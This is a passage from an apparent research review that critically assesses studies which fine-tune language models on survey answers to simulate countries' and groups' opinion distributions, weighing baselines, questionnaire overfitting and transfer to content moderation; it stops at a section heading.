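The obvious baseline for predicting new respondents' answers is the answers of the respondents already in the sample. Huang, Li and Shao (2025) are unusual in including this baseline in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*. For each of 20 WVS questions, they drew 4,000 respondents from about 92,000, divided them into groups by five or six background characteristics, and tried to recover each group's answers in the full survey. They repeated this with four other surveys.

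| Method, with Llama-3-8B | Wasserstein distance, WVS | Average over five surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.772 | 0.951 |
| The sample's own shares, without a model | 0.144 | 0.135 |
| Fine-tuning on the sample's distributions | 0.126 | 0.139 |
| Distribution shift alignment | 0.086 | 0.113 |

Ordinary fine-tuning does much better than the untrained model, but taking the answer shares directly from the sample does about as well as fine-tuning, and slightly better on average.

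Huang and colleagues' own method, distribution shift alignment, adds a second stage of training. It estimates how answers shift when one characteristic changes, say from rural to urban, by pooling many pairs of groups that differ only in that characteristic. It then moves the prediction for the smaller group in each pair towards what that shift implies. Predictions for a group with ten respondents can therefore draw on data from larger groups. They estimate that the method reduces the survey data needed for a given accuracy by 53 to 69%. This helps small surveys, but the model still needs respondents for every question.

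### New countries and new questions

Cao and colleagues trained on about 150 questions from 46 countries, on topics including social values, trust, migration, corruption, and science and technology. They used 35 questions on religion and ethics for validation and kept 61 political questions, including the Andorran question, for testing.

They also kept two groups of countries out of training: the eight African countries in the survey, and eleven countries with medium GDP, such as Malaysia, Greece, Peru and New Zealand. Nigeria and Morocco are in both groups, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

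The researchers trained rank-8 LoRA adapters for seven models: Vicuna-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, and three Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs), with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been trained further to follow requests. The table shows 1 − JSD for the two versions of Llama-3-8B.

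| Test | Base, before | Base, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen questions, African countries | 0.768 | 0.858 | 0.650 | 0.881 |
| Seen questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.781 | 0.877 | 0.657 | 0.890 |
| Unseen questions, training countries | 0.749 | 0.770 | 0.585 | 0.777 |
| Unseen questions, African countries | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.589 | 0.783 |
| Unseen questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.770 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.784 |
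| Average | 0.765 | 0.812 | 0.613 | 0.823 |

After training, the instruction-tuned model scores 0.88 to 0.89 on seen questions in new countries and about 0.78 on unseen questions. It therefore handles new countries much better than new questions, as one would expect if it mostly learned how people in general answer each question.

The three rows for unseen questions are further, weak evidence of this. The model had trained on about 150 answers from each of the 46 training countries and none from the others. If it had learned the training countries' values, it should have improved more on their political answers than on other countries'. Instead it improved by 0.192 in the training countries, 0.194 in the African ones and 0.200 in the medium-GDP ones. The groups may differ in how predictable they are, but they started from almost the same score, so any benefit from having seen a country's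 other answers must be small.

Whether unseen questions are harder depends partly on the model and the measure, as results for the three Qwen models show. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen, for example, scored 0.851 on seen questions in the medium-GDP countries and 0.861 on unseen ones, but by Wasserstein distance it did better on the seen questions (0.070 against 0.099).

For seen questions in a new country, the natural rival is the average answer of the 46 training countries. Cao and colleagues tested this and report a score of only 0.509 for Africa and 0.518 for the medium-GDP countries. For unseen questions, where the same baseline falls back on a "uniform random distribution", they report about 0.36. These figures look too low. On the Andorran question, equal probabilities score at least 0.895, and political opinion is divided in most countries. The baseline may have used randomly drawn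 probabilities instead of equal ones, though that would not explain the low scores on seen questions. Until someone repeats this comparison, it remains unclear how far the trained models improve on copying the average country. (Cao and colleagues also tested the models with the wrong country in the prompt and with shuffled answer options.)

The reported scores also leave out questions on religion and ethics, which were used only for validation. Religion is the topic where Wedgwood and colleagues found that a country prompt helped most.

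### How much depends on the starting model?

On unseen questions in the training countries, the base version of Llama-3-8B gained 0.021, reaching 0.770, and the instruction-tuned version gained 0.192, reaching 0.777. The instruction-tuned version gained nine times as much because it started much lower.

The same happened with all seven models. Their average scores ranged from 0.613 to 0.765 before training and from 0.801 to 0.826 after. Model size and general ability made little difference to the result, and Vicuna, the oldest model, finished close to the others.

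Instruction tuning tends to make a model confident in one answer. Suh and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-chat often put most of its probability on a single letter such as "A". Before training on survey answers, its Wasserstein distance from American opinion was 0.308, much worse than the 0.178 of a uniform guess. Training reduced the distance to 0.109, while the base model's fell from 0.173 to 0.106. Much of the chat model's improvement must therefore come from no longer putting nearly all its probability on one option, which it could learn from any survey in which people disagree.

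The base model's gains are a better guide to what the survey content adds. For Llama-3-8B, they average 0.093 on seen questions and 0.015 on unseen ones. Wasserstein distance falls by 37 to 44% on seen questions and 10 to 17% on unseen ones, which is a little more favourable. Even so, some of the improvement may come from practice with the answer format, since a base model has not been trained to choose from lettered options when asked.

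### A different survey

Cao and colleagues also tested two of their trained models on the Pew Global Attitudes Survey, for ten of the training countries and for the medium-GDP countries.

| Model | Training countries, before | After | Medium-GDP countries, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.617 | 0.767 | 0.613 | 0.755 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 0.690 | 0.725 | 0.668 | 0.709 |

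Llama's final scores are only slightly below its 0.78 on unseen WVS questions. Switching to a new survey therefore lowered its scores little more than new questions alone did, perhaps because Cao and colleagues put both surveys into the same prompt template. Llama's most probable option matched the population's most common answer on 56% of questions in the training countries, up from 47%, and on 57% in the others, up from 45%.

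Vicuna gained much less, 0.035 and 0.041. It began with a better match than Llama, so training had less overconfidence to remove. The Pew test doesn't include the base version of Llama, which would have shown more clearly whether opinions learned from the WVS carry over.

*ACE-Align* provides a second cross-survey test, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It trains all its models on the WVS and, for 11 countries, tests them on the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), which has its own questionnaire. The ISSP data do not cover Egypt, Ethiopia or Nigeria, so for those countries it tests the models on a held-out fifth of the WVS data. The score is 100 times one minus the normalised Wasserstein distance.

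The paper compares several kinds of training, including Cao and colleagues' method. Its own method adds a loss for differences between groups: if married Germans answer differently from otherwise similar unmarried ones, the model's answers should shift by the same amount when the prompt changes from one to the other. Averaging the country scores by survey, for prompts that state two personal characteristics, gives these changes:

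| Training on WVS answers | 11 countries, tested on ISSP | 3 African countries, tested on WVS |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained score | 83.1 | 74.7 |
| Modal answers only | −1.9 | +0.9 |
| Full distributions, as in Cao and colleagues | +1.8 | +7.9 |
| Modal answers and differences between groups | +3.5 | +8.4 |

Cao and colleagues' method gained more than four times as much on the survey it trained on as on the new survey, the ISSP. Some of this difference must be due to the African countries' lower starting scores, which left more room to improve. Still, the 1.8-point gain on the ISSP is modest, and training on modal answers made the match with the new survey worse. *CultureLLM* trained on modal answers too, though with reworded questions that the *ACE-Align* comparison leaves out.

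### American groups and many more questions

About 150 training questions may be too few for a model to learn how a population's opinions are related. Suh and colleagues built a dataset, SubPOP, with more than twenty times as many. It covers only groups within the United States, so it can't show whether a model learns the values of other countries, but it can show how much a larger and more varied set of questions helps.

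The training data consist of 3,229 questions from 53 rounds of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Each question has answers from 22 groups, such as Southerners, college graduates, Republicans, Hindus and people with incomes below $30,000. That makes about 70,000 response distributions, each for one group and one question. The first test, OpinionQA, has about 500 contentious questions from other rounds of the same panel. The second has 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different organisation runs. Suh and colleagues used text embeddings to search for questions that appeared in both the training set and OpinionQA.

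| Base model | OpinionQA, before | After | GSS, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |
| Resampled respondents | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

The figures are Wasserstein distances, so lower is better. The last row gives the distance between a random resample of the real respondents and the published result, which is about as close as any prediction could get. Suh and colleagues report cuts of 32 to 46% on OpinionQA and 39 to 42% on the GSS. The distances in the table give the same range for the GSS, but 32 to 40% for OpinionQA.

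This is stronger evidence of generalisation than the cross-national studies provide. The models are base models, so overconfidence from instruction tuning can't explain the gains. Training also beat prompting the models with the group's real answer distributions on the five most similar training questions. Prompting gave a distance on OpinionQA of between 0.166 and 0.186, little better than a uniform guess and sometimes worse. However, it required base models to write out a distribution in a fixed data format, which they may do badly regardless of how well they can predict the group's answers.

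New topics were not consistently harder. Llama-2-7B's distance fell by 24% on the survey round about guns, a topic that no training round was devoted to. It fell by 31% on gender and leadership, which both the training and test data cover, and by 67% on trust in science.

Llama-2-7B closed an average of 43% of the gap between its score before fine-tuning and the resampling limit for groups missing from the training data, such as people over 65, compared with 47% for groups it had trained on. This test is easier than it sounds, because people over 65 also belong to other groups, such as Southerners, Protestants or Republicans, so their answers were already part of the training distributions under those labels. Predicting a country missing from the WVS training data is a stricter test, because that data includes none of the country's people.

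Training on more questions helped, but with diminishing returns. A random quarter of the data gave 72 to 78% of the full improvement. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reduce its distance from 0.096 to 0.07, which is still more than twice the resampling limit. The WVS has only 259 non-demographic questions, so a cross-national project on that scale would have to combine many surveys.

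### Newer cross-national tests

Huang and colleagues ran distribution shift alignment on Cao and colleagues' splits. Their baseline figures for two Qwen3 models are identical to those Cao and colleagues reported for the distilled Qwen models, so only the Llama-3-8B results can be compared directly. For that model, the Jensen-Shannon measure fell from 0.230 to 0.207 on new questions, from 0.142 to 0.133 in African countries, and from 0.227 to 0.217 when both the questions and the countries were new. These improvements are small, and the measure is still much higher for new questions than for new countries.

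*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (September 2026) used larger and newer models but a much smaller questionnaire. Its models trained on 100,000 individual answers to 15 WVS questions from 12 countries, then predicted individual answers to six other questions on related topics. Preference training raised accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9% for Tulu 3 70B and from 38.4% to 53.0% for Qwen 3.5 9B.

Always giving each question's most common answer, whatever the respondent's country, would have scored 52.6%. Qwen gained almost 15 points, which brought it level with this rule. Tulu did better, but its result is uncertain because there were only six test questions (95% interval 52.0% to 63.8%). The prompts also contained some information about the answers, because they described the respondent's values using two indices calculated from WVS items, including two of the six test questions.

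The paper also cites an American study by Kim and Lee, whose model was good at filling in individuals' opinions for years when the General Social Survey omitted a question, but weaker on questions that had never appeared in the survey.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly reran Cao and colleagues' method in *Demographic Pluralism*, which appeared in the same month. They trained four models on 730 questions from the WVS and Pew surveys and tested them on 1,191 others. They split the questions at random, so many test questions were probably similar to ones in the training set. That should make the test easier than one on a block of political questions.

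Their own method needs no survey answers. It divides a country into groups using public statistics on age, sex, education, religion and ethnicity, then has Mistral-7B write several possible points of view for each group. A model answers from each point of view, and the method averages the resulting answer distributions. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance, where lower is better.

| Model | Country prompt | Trained on survey distributions | Averaged points of view |
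|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.327 | 0.217 | 0.292 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.417 | 0.362 | 0.272 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.394 | 0.539 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.406 | 0.314 | 0.281 |

Training on real survey answers helped three of the four models on unseen questions, and for Mistral-7B it gave the best result in the table. For the other three models, averaging many generated points of view worked better than training. However, averaging takes far more computing for each prediction, and part of its advantage may come simply from spreading probability over more options.

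Training made Qwen2.5-7B much worse than a plain country prompt. Wu and colleagues ran each method once and trained every model for the same five passes through the data, so different settings might have prevented this. But Cao and colleagues had similar trouble with an original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its training loss hardly converged, and they suggested that its earlier safety training might be the cause.

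## How much of the gain comes from learning the questionnaire?

Most of the models in these tests trained on survey questions and then answered survey questions, usually in the same layout. A model can get better at this without learning anything about a particular country. Questionnaire overfitting is improvement that comes from learning the survey's items, answer format or usual answer patterns instead of a culture's values. It can happen in at least four ways:

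- The model learns the answer format. It replies with a lettered option, and spreads its probability over several options instead of putting nearly all of it on one.
- The model learns which positions are popular, for example that few people choose the last option on a certain kind of scale.
- The model learns the answers that are usual in any country. The first WVS question asks how important family is, and in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* every model predicted about 88 to 90% of individual answers to it correctly. Answering "very important" for everyone would probably do about as well.
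- The model connects particular wordings with particular answers, and fails when a question raises the same issue in other words.

Knowing the usual answers is real knowledge about people, and it helps in simulating a survey. But it isn't knowledge of a culture.

### Asking about the wrong country

Cao and colleagues ran the most useful test of how much of the gain comes from learning the questionnaire. They replaced the country in each test question with another chosen at random from the survey, but still scored the model against the original country's answers. For example, they might ask the model to predict Vietnam's answers and score it against Egypt's. If training had taught the model only the format and the usual answers, the swap would not lower its score.

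The table gives average 1 − JSD over their five test sets. The last two columns show how much of the gain from training remains when the prompt names the wrong country:

$$\text{share} = \frac{S_{\text{trained, wrong}} - S_{\text{untrained}}}{S_{\text{trained, right}} - S_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

| Model | Untrained | Trained, wrong country | Trained, right country | Share of gain that remains | Same share, by Wasserstein distance |
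|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 0.749 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 68% | 80% |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.819 | 51% | 63% |
| Llama-3-8B base | 0.765 | 0.787 | 0.812 | 47% | 77% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 | 82% | 87% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.801 | 90% | 86% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 0.721 | 0.795 | 0.826 | 70% | 72% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 0.701 | 0.796 | 0.822 | 79% | 88% |

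For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 0.173 of the 0.210 gain, or 82%, does not depend on having the correct country. For the base version, the share is 47%, or 77% when measured by Wasserstein distance.

Cao and colleagues emphasise a different comparison. They point out that trained models respond more to the named country than untrained ones do, and conclude that training made the models better at capturing cultural nuances. Their table supports the first part. Naming the right country instead of a wrong one raises the score by an average of 0.005 before training and 0.026 after it. (The percentages in their text are much larger than this. They report a drop of 16.7% for trained models given the wrong country, where the scores in the table give about 3%.)

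Both readings are correct, and together they explain why the shares differ so much between models. With training, the benefit of naming the right country grew by 0.023 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by 0.024 in the base version. Across all seven models, it grew by 0.016 to 0.029, while the total gain ranged from 0.047 to 0.210. Training seems to teach every model a similar amount about countries. The rest of the gain depends mostly on how badly the model handled survey questions before training.

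The base version of Llama also provides the best evidence that some of this knowledge carries over to new questions. Its average score on unseen questions rose from 0.759 to 0.775 with the right country and stayed at 0.759 with the wrong one. So the whole gain depended on the country, but it was very small.

Countries often answer alike, so even a perfect model would score fairly well with the wrong country, and the 82% is therefore not the share of the gain that is worthless. Suppose the real answers of two random countries had an average 1 − JSD of 0.85. A perfect model would then score 1 with the right country and 0.85 with the wrong one, and it would keep 61% of its improvement over the untrained Llama after the swap. But the wrong country can also mislead a model that uses the country in its prompt. A trained model with no country in its prompt might score above 0.786, in which case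 more than 82% of the gain would be possible without naming a country. Cao and colleagues don't report a number for the similarity between real countries or a test without a country.

The wrong-country scores are another reason to doubt the low score of the average-country baseline (0.509 for seen questions in Africa). The trained Llama scored 0.826 on the same questions even with the wrong country in its prompt. A second baseline, which copies the real answers to the most similar training question from the most similar country, scored only 0.518. Another country's real answers to the same question should score about as well as Llama did with the wrong country, unless the search for similar questions often picked a different question.

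*The Limits of Simulated Societies* allows a similar calculation for individual answers. Giving each country's most common answer to each question scores 63.2%, 10.6 points more than the rule that ignores countries. After training, Tulu 3 70B scored halfway between the two, while Qwen 3.5 9B only matched the rule that ignores countries.

### Shuffling the options

Cao and colleagues also tested the trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the answer options in a different order to check whether it had learned to favour certain letters.

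| Test | Normal | Wrong country | Shuffled options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen questions, African countries | 0.881 | 0.826 | 0.820 |
| Seen questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.890 | 0.833 | 0.815 |
| Unseen questions, training countries | 0.777 | 0.756 | 0.753 |
| Unseen questions, African countries | 0.783 | 0.751 | 0.761 |
| Unseen questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.784 | 0.764 | 0.761 |
| Average | 0.823 | 0.786 | 0.782 |

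They call the drop small compared with the effect of fine-tuning and conclude that option order is not a major concern. The average drop of 0.041 is only a fifth of the total gain, but it is slightly larger than the 0.037 drop from naming the wrong country. If the wrong-country drop is enough to show that the model has learned about countries, then the option-order drop is also enough to show that it has learned about the positions of the answer options.

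The drop averages 0.068 on seen questions and 0.023 on unseen ones. An unfamiliar layout should lower both scores about equally, so the model has probably learned how answers to each training question are usually distributed across the letters. Alternatively, scores on the seen questions may have dropped more because they were higher to begin with.

Shuffling is a harsh test because it breaks up ordered scales. "Not at all interested" may end up between "very interested" and "somewhat interested", which a human respondent might find confusing too. Reversing the options would keep the scale in order and change every position except the middle one on scales with an odd number of options. Researchers could also shuffle or reverse the options during training, so that positions carry no information. They would also need the untrained model's score on the reordered questions, which Cao and colleagues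 don't give.

There is less evidence on whether the gain carries over to new wordings. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to give lower ratings to one of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten values at a time. The average rating of that value fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points on descriptions that were not in the training data, while ratings of the other nine values moved by only 0.18 to 0.56 points. So training on survey-style items can carry over to new wordings of the same value. However, the researchers chose the target ratings themselves, and the test also used ratings, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model can learn a real population's values.

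### Do the answers fit together?

A model can match the national shares on each question without combining opinions as people do. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* applied its measure, the difference between the correlations in a model's answers and those in people's, to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and no survey training. Each conversation with a model covered 143 WVS questions and counted as one respondent.

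The human populations it compared were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart on this measure. The models were between 1.1 and 2.1 away from the human populations, so every model differed more from people than Americans differ from Iranians. This was mostly because the models' answers were too consistent. The overall strength of the correlations was about 1.66 for humans and as high as 3.33 for Qwen 2.5.

Matching the average answers to single questions did not help models match the correlations between answers. When Mistral 7B explained its reasoning before each answer, the mean squared difference between its average answers and those of Americans was 0.022, about as small as the differences between Western countries, but its correlations were 1.62 away from the American ones. Llama 3 matched the average answers less well (0.059) but came closer on the correlations (1.29). Across all the set-ups, models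 that matched the average answers better tended to match the correlations worse, though the relationship was weak to moderate (−0.39).

The same study found that the scoring procedure can affect the result more than the country does. Mistral's difference was 0.022 when the researchers sampled its answers at random, but 0.188 when they took the most probable next word at every step. By comparison, Germany and Iran are only 0.069 apart.

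These models had no persona prompts, so their repeated runs did not represent different kinds of people. Some of the excess consistency may also come from the single conversation, in which early answers can influence later ones. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared persona prompts with trained adapters, using Phi-3-mini as the base model. They took the adapters from OpinionGPT, an earlier project that trained them on posts from Reddit communities such as r/AskAGerman.

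For eight of ten groups, the adapters came closer than persona prompts to the survey's answers on single WVS questions. Williams and colleagues then measured which pairs of answers rise and fall together across the groups, and correlated the models' pattern with the real one. The correlation was 0.090 for the adapters and 0.158 for the persona prompts, compared with about 0 for randomly rearranged answers and 0.999 between two halves of the real sample. With ten groups this is a rough test, but the adapters had clearly improved on single answers without reproducing the relationships between them.

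Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, tested the kind of training that Cao and colleagues use. Their data came from the European Social Survey's 21 questions on values and an international survey of teachers. They measured how well answers to related questions agree with Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{r}{r-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \text{Var}(Y_j)}{\text{Var}\left(\sum_j Y_j\right)}\right),$$

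where $Y_j$ is the answer to question $j$ and $r$ is the number of questions. If the answers are unrelated, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances and $\alpha$ is 0. If they agree perfectly and have equal variances, it is 1.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on the European questions, in countries that were missing from the training data. Lower is better.

| Training | Divergence on single questions | Error in alpha |
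|---|---|---|
| None | 0.084 | 0.625 |
| One question at a time | 0.014 | 0.493 |
| Complete questionnaires, adjusted to match the single-question shares | 0.014 | 0.028 |

Training on one question at a time removed five sixths of the error on single questions but only a fifth of the error in alpha. This is because the model draws each answer separately, so only the background in the prompt connects a simulated respondent's answers.

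The better method adds a second model that predicts each answer using the respondent's earlier answers. A program then reweights whole questionnaires until the share of each answer matches the first model's prediction. The survey already contained information about how opinions are related, but training on single questions discarded it.

Huang and colleagues also found some evidence for single-question training. They changed characteristics such as age or education in the respondents' profiles and compared the change in the model's answers with the real difference between the corresponding groups. On held-out questions, the average error fell from 0.262 scale points without training to 0.169 with it. This suggests that the model learned something about how groups differ. But they don't report the error of a model whose answers never change, so part of the improvement could come from the model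 reacting less to the profile.

### Unrelated training also changes the answers

All these comparisons start from a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, so it is easy to credit any change to the survey data. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) show why this is risky in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*. They trained mT5-small, a multilingual model with 300 million parameters, to fill in missing words in sentences from Wikipedia, news articles, the Bible or the Quran. Before and after this training, the model answered 237 two-option questions based on the WVS in 13 languages.

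Training on just 2,000 sentences changed between 7% and 43% of the model's answers, depending on the text and the languages. Choenni and colleagues also report how training on the Bible or the Quran changed the correlation with real survey answers from four countries. The correlation rose in 55 of the 104 combinations of text, country and test language.

After training on the Quran in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian, the correlation between the model's German answers and those of real Germans rose by an average of 0.18. These translations can't have taught the model what Germans think. Choenni and colleagues traced the changes back to individual training sentences and found that the sentences behind the same change differed between languages. They suggest that the meaning of the text may not be the main cause.

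mT5-small is tiny by current standards and matched every country poorly to begin with, so larger models may be more stable. But newer models also change their expressed values during ordinary training. In Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues' *Value Drifts* (2025), Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters trained on general instruction data and then answered 550 open questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Real chat logs raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's probability of a neutral reply on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. A set of synthetic instructions raised its probability of a supportive reply by 15 points instead. GPT-4o judged the replies as free text, so the experiment doesn't show how the models' WVS answers would have changed.

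A study of survey training therefore also needs to train a second model for as long on unrelated data, ideally multiple-choice questions with divided answers and no cultural content. Of the training studies described so far, Liu and colleagues' comes closest to this. They trained a model on mathematics tutoring, which produced about a fifth of the gain from their cultural conversations.

### What would a convincing study include?

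The table lists the main controls and the studies that used them.

| Control | What it checks | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong country, or no country, in the test prompt | Whether the gain depends on the country | Cao and colleagues, wrong country only |
| Country labels shuffled in the training data | The same, with format, wording and usual answers held equal | None of the studies described so far |
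| One answer for all countries | Usual answers | *The Limits of Simulated Societies*; Cao and colleagues, with doubtful scores |
| Options in a new order | Learned positions | Cao and colleagues, in testing only |
| New wordings or another survey | Learned items | *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*; Cao and colleagues; *ACE-Align* |
| Training on unrelated data | The effect of any training at all | Liu and colleagues |
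| Groups that the training did not target | Side effects on other people's answers | Czolgowski and Iyasele |
| Correlations between answers | Whether opinions fit together | Huang and colleagues; Williams and colleagues |
| A second sample of real respondents | The best score one could expect | Suh and colleagues; Huang and colleagues; Williams and colleagues |

The most informative additional test would be a single training run with the country labels shuffled. For each question, each country's name would be paired with the answers of a randomly chosen country, so the model would minimize its loss by giving every country the average answer. If a model trained on the correct labels does better than this one, the difference must come from learning which opinions go with which country.

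Czolgowski and Iyasele found that checking groups outside the training target also matters. They trained the Polish model Bielik-11B on the five personas it matched worst, out of 63, and reduced its error by 16.8%, with all five improving. After training, its worst matches were older Chinese people instead of older Americans. That could have happened only because the Americans improved, but they concluded from the results by country that training had redistributed the error instead of removing it.

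No one has yet tested a survey-trained model with controls as complete as those that *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) applied to 37 prompted models. The study compared the models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work. It swapped the characteristics in the profiles, tested whether the models could recite the questionnaire, and measured how well real answers from the same people would score. It also included purely statistical models. One of these, a Gaussian copula that copies the answer shares and correlations of other respondents, scored 0.82 on the combined measure of similarity, while the best language model scored 0.81. A language model trained on thousands of survey answers should have to beat a statistical model fitted to the same answers.

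## Do the gains reach tasks outside the survey?

Most of the tests so far ask models trained on survey answers more survey questions, such as how important religion is. People rarely ask an assistant questions like that. They are more likely to ask whether a joke will offend their in-laws, or whether they have to lend money to a cousin. If survey training teaches a model a culture's values, it should also improve its answers to these everyday questions.

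Two projects are most directly relevant to whether the gains reach tasks outside the survey. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Farid Adilazuarda, Chen Cecilia Liu, Iryna Gurevych and Alham Fikri Aji repeated CultureLLM's method on newer models and tested them on judging offensive posts. Yao and colleagues asked people in four Asian countries to fill in values questionnaires and decide what to do in particular situations, then compared the two sets of responses.

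### CultureLLM's recipe on newer models

Adilazuarda and colleagues added Greek to CultureLLM's nine cultures and trained a separate rank-64 LoRA adapter for each of the ten, making six passes through CultureLLM's reworded WVS questions. They tested the models on CultureLLM's 59 datasets, nearly all of them for content moderation. They prompted the untrained models to act as a chatbot that understands the country's culture.

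The table shows average F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, with each adapter tested on its own culture, and the share of replies from which the scoring program could not read an answer.

| Model | F1, untrained | F1, WVS adapters | Unusable replies, untrained | Unusable replies, WVS adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 23.77 | 27.21 | 20.12% | 14.68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 30.00 | 27.98 | 21.20% | 10.82% |
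| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 40.43 | 39.22 | 13.23% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 49.13 | 48.49 | 9.4% | 0% |

Only the base model improved. The three instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what people actually use, all got slightly worse.

The effect on a given culture also depended heavily on the model. Training on the Mexican and Argentine answers lowered the instruction-tuned Llama's score on the Spanish tests by 13.3 points, but raised Gemma's by 9.8 and Qwen's by 5.6. Chinese was the only culture on which all four models improved. If the survey answers themselves were useful for judging posts, they would probably help different models with the same cultures.

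These results also conflict with *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, where adapters trained on CultureLLM's data raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on ten of the same tasks from 40.3 to 47.9. The two studies used the same training method and model family, so the difference probably comes from details such as the prompts, the choice of tasks and how each program parses the replies.

### Better judgement or better formatting?

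The base model's gain seems to come from the drop in unusable replies. In one example, the model was asked whether a German post insulting a political party was offensive. It repeated the question and then started copying out the post instead of giving a label. Such a reply counts as an error even if the model understands German politics well.

Survey pairs train a model to pick one option and stop, whichever country's answers they contain. Here the training pairs and the test prompts also shared a layout, with a line that starts with "Question" followed by one that starts with "Answer".

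A rough calculation separates the two effects. If unusable replies count as wrong, then

$$\text{score} \approx \text{share of usable replies} \times \text{score on the usable ones}.$$

The base Llama's score on usable replies rose from about 29.8 (23.77 / 0.799) before training to about 31.9 (27.21 / 0.853) after it. If that score had stayed at 29.8, the extra usable replies alone would have raised the overall score from 23.77 to 25.4, about half of the actual gain. The instruction-tuned Llama's score on usable replies fell from 38.1 to 31.4, Gemma's fell by about 7 points, and Qwen's by about 6. These three models answered in the right format more often, but their answers seem to have become worse.

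F1 doesn't scale exactly like this, and the rates for the trained models seem to include every adapter on every culture's tests, so the figures are approximate. Even so, a model that gives more usable replies and still scores lower must be choosing the wrong label more often. Adilazuarda and colleagues likewise conclude that WVS training improves instruction following in general but not necessarily a model's understanding of cultural values.

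An adapter trained on all ten cultures together gives further evidence for this. It raised the instruction-tuned Llama's average to 34.57, 6.6 points above the separate adapters, and did better than them on every culture except Greek. For the base model, joint and separate training scored about the same (27.39 and 27.21). The template for the survey pairs doesn't name the culture, so the joint adapter was apparently trained on contradictory answers to the same question, with nothing to show which culture each answer came from. It can hardly have learned what Koreans think from this, yet it scored 5.7 points higher on the Korean tests than the Korean adapter did. It had about ten times as much training data, which gave it more practice with the format.

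Both Llama models score far below the 45 or so that tossing a coin would, before and after training. One possible cause is that they tend to choose the first option, which in many of the prompts is "Offensive" or "Hatespeech". In one of the Turkish collections, 19% of the posts are offensive, so labeling every post offensive would give a macro F1 of only 16. When scores are this low, changes of two or three points in either direction are weak evidence about culture.

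### Does each adapter do best on its own culture?

Average scores can't show whether the Korean adapter learned anything specifically Korean. For this, Adilazuarda and colleagues tested every adapter on every culture and summarised the results in a score they call C-DIST, for cultural distinctiveness. Let $M_{ij}$ be the F1 score of culture $i$'s adapter on culture $j$'s tests. For $n$ cultures,

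$$\text{C-DIST} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{ii}}{\max_j M_{ji}}.$$

Each term in C-DIST divides an adapter's score on its own culture by the best score any adapter reached on that culture. If every adapter is the best one for its own culture, C-DIST is 1.

Here is an invented example with two cultures:

| Adapter | Arabic tests | Korean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 40 | 50 |
| Korean | 50 | 60 |

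On the Arabic tests, the Arabic adapter scores 40 and the best adapter scores 50, so the ratio is 40/50 = 0.80. On the Korean tests, the Korean adapter is the best, with a score of 60, so the ratio is 60/60 = 1. C-DIST is the average of the two ratios, 0.90.

The example also shows that adapters can get a high C-DIST without specialising. The Korean adapter is better at everything, and nothing suggests that the Arabic adapter learned about Arab culture, but the score is still high. Two adapters that gave identical answers would tie on both tests and get a perfect score of 1. A low C-DIST does show that adapters are failing on their own cultures, but a high one can mean either that they have specialised or that they hardly differ.

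With WVS data alone, C-DIST was 0.76 for the instruction-tuned Llama. The useful comparison is with the other cultures' adapters. Calculated in the same way from the full table of results, they average 0.72, so having the right culture's adapter was worth only 0.04. Only two of the ten adapters, the Chinese and the Spanish, were the best on their own culture, and one would expect one in ten by chance. The Spanish adapter was also the best on the Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Greek, Portuguese and Turkish tests. (This reads the rows of the table as adapters, as its caption does. A remark in the text about the Spanish tests seems to read them the other way round.)

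### Adding descriptions and stories

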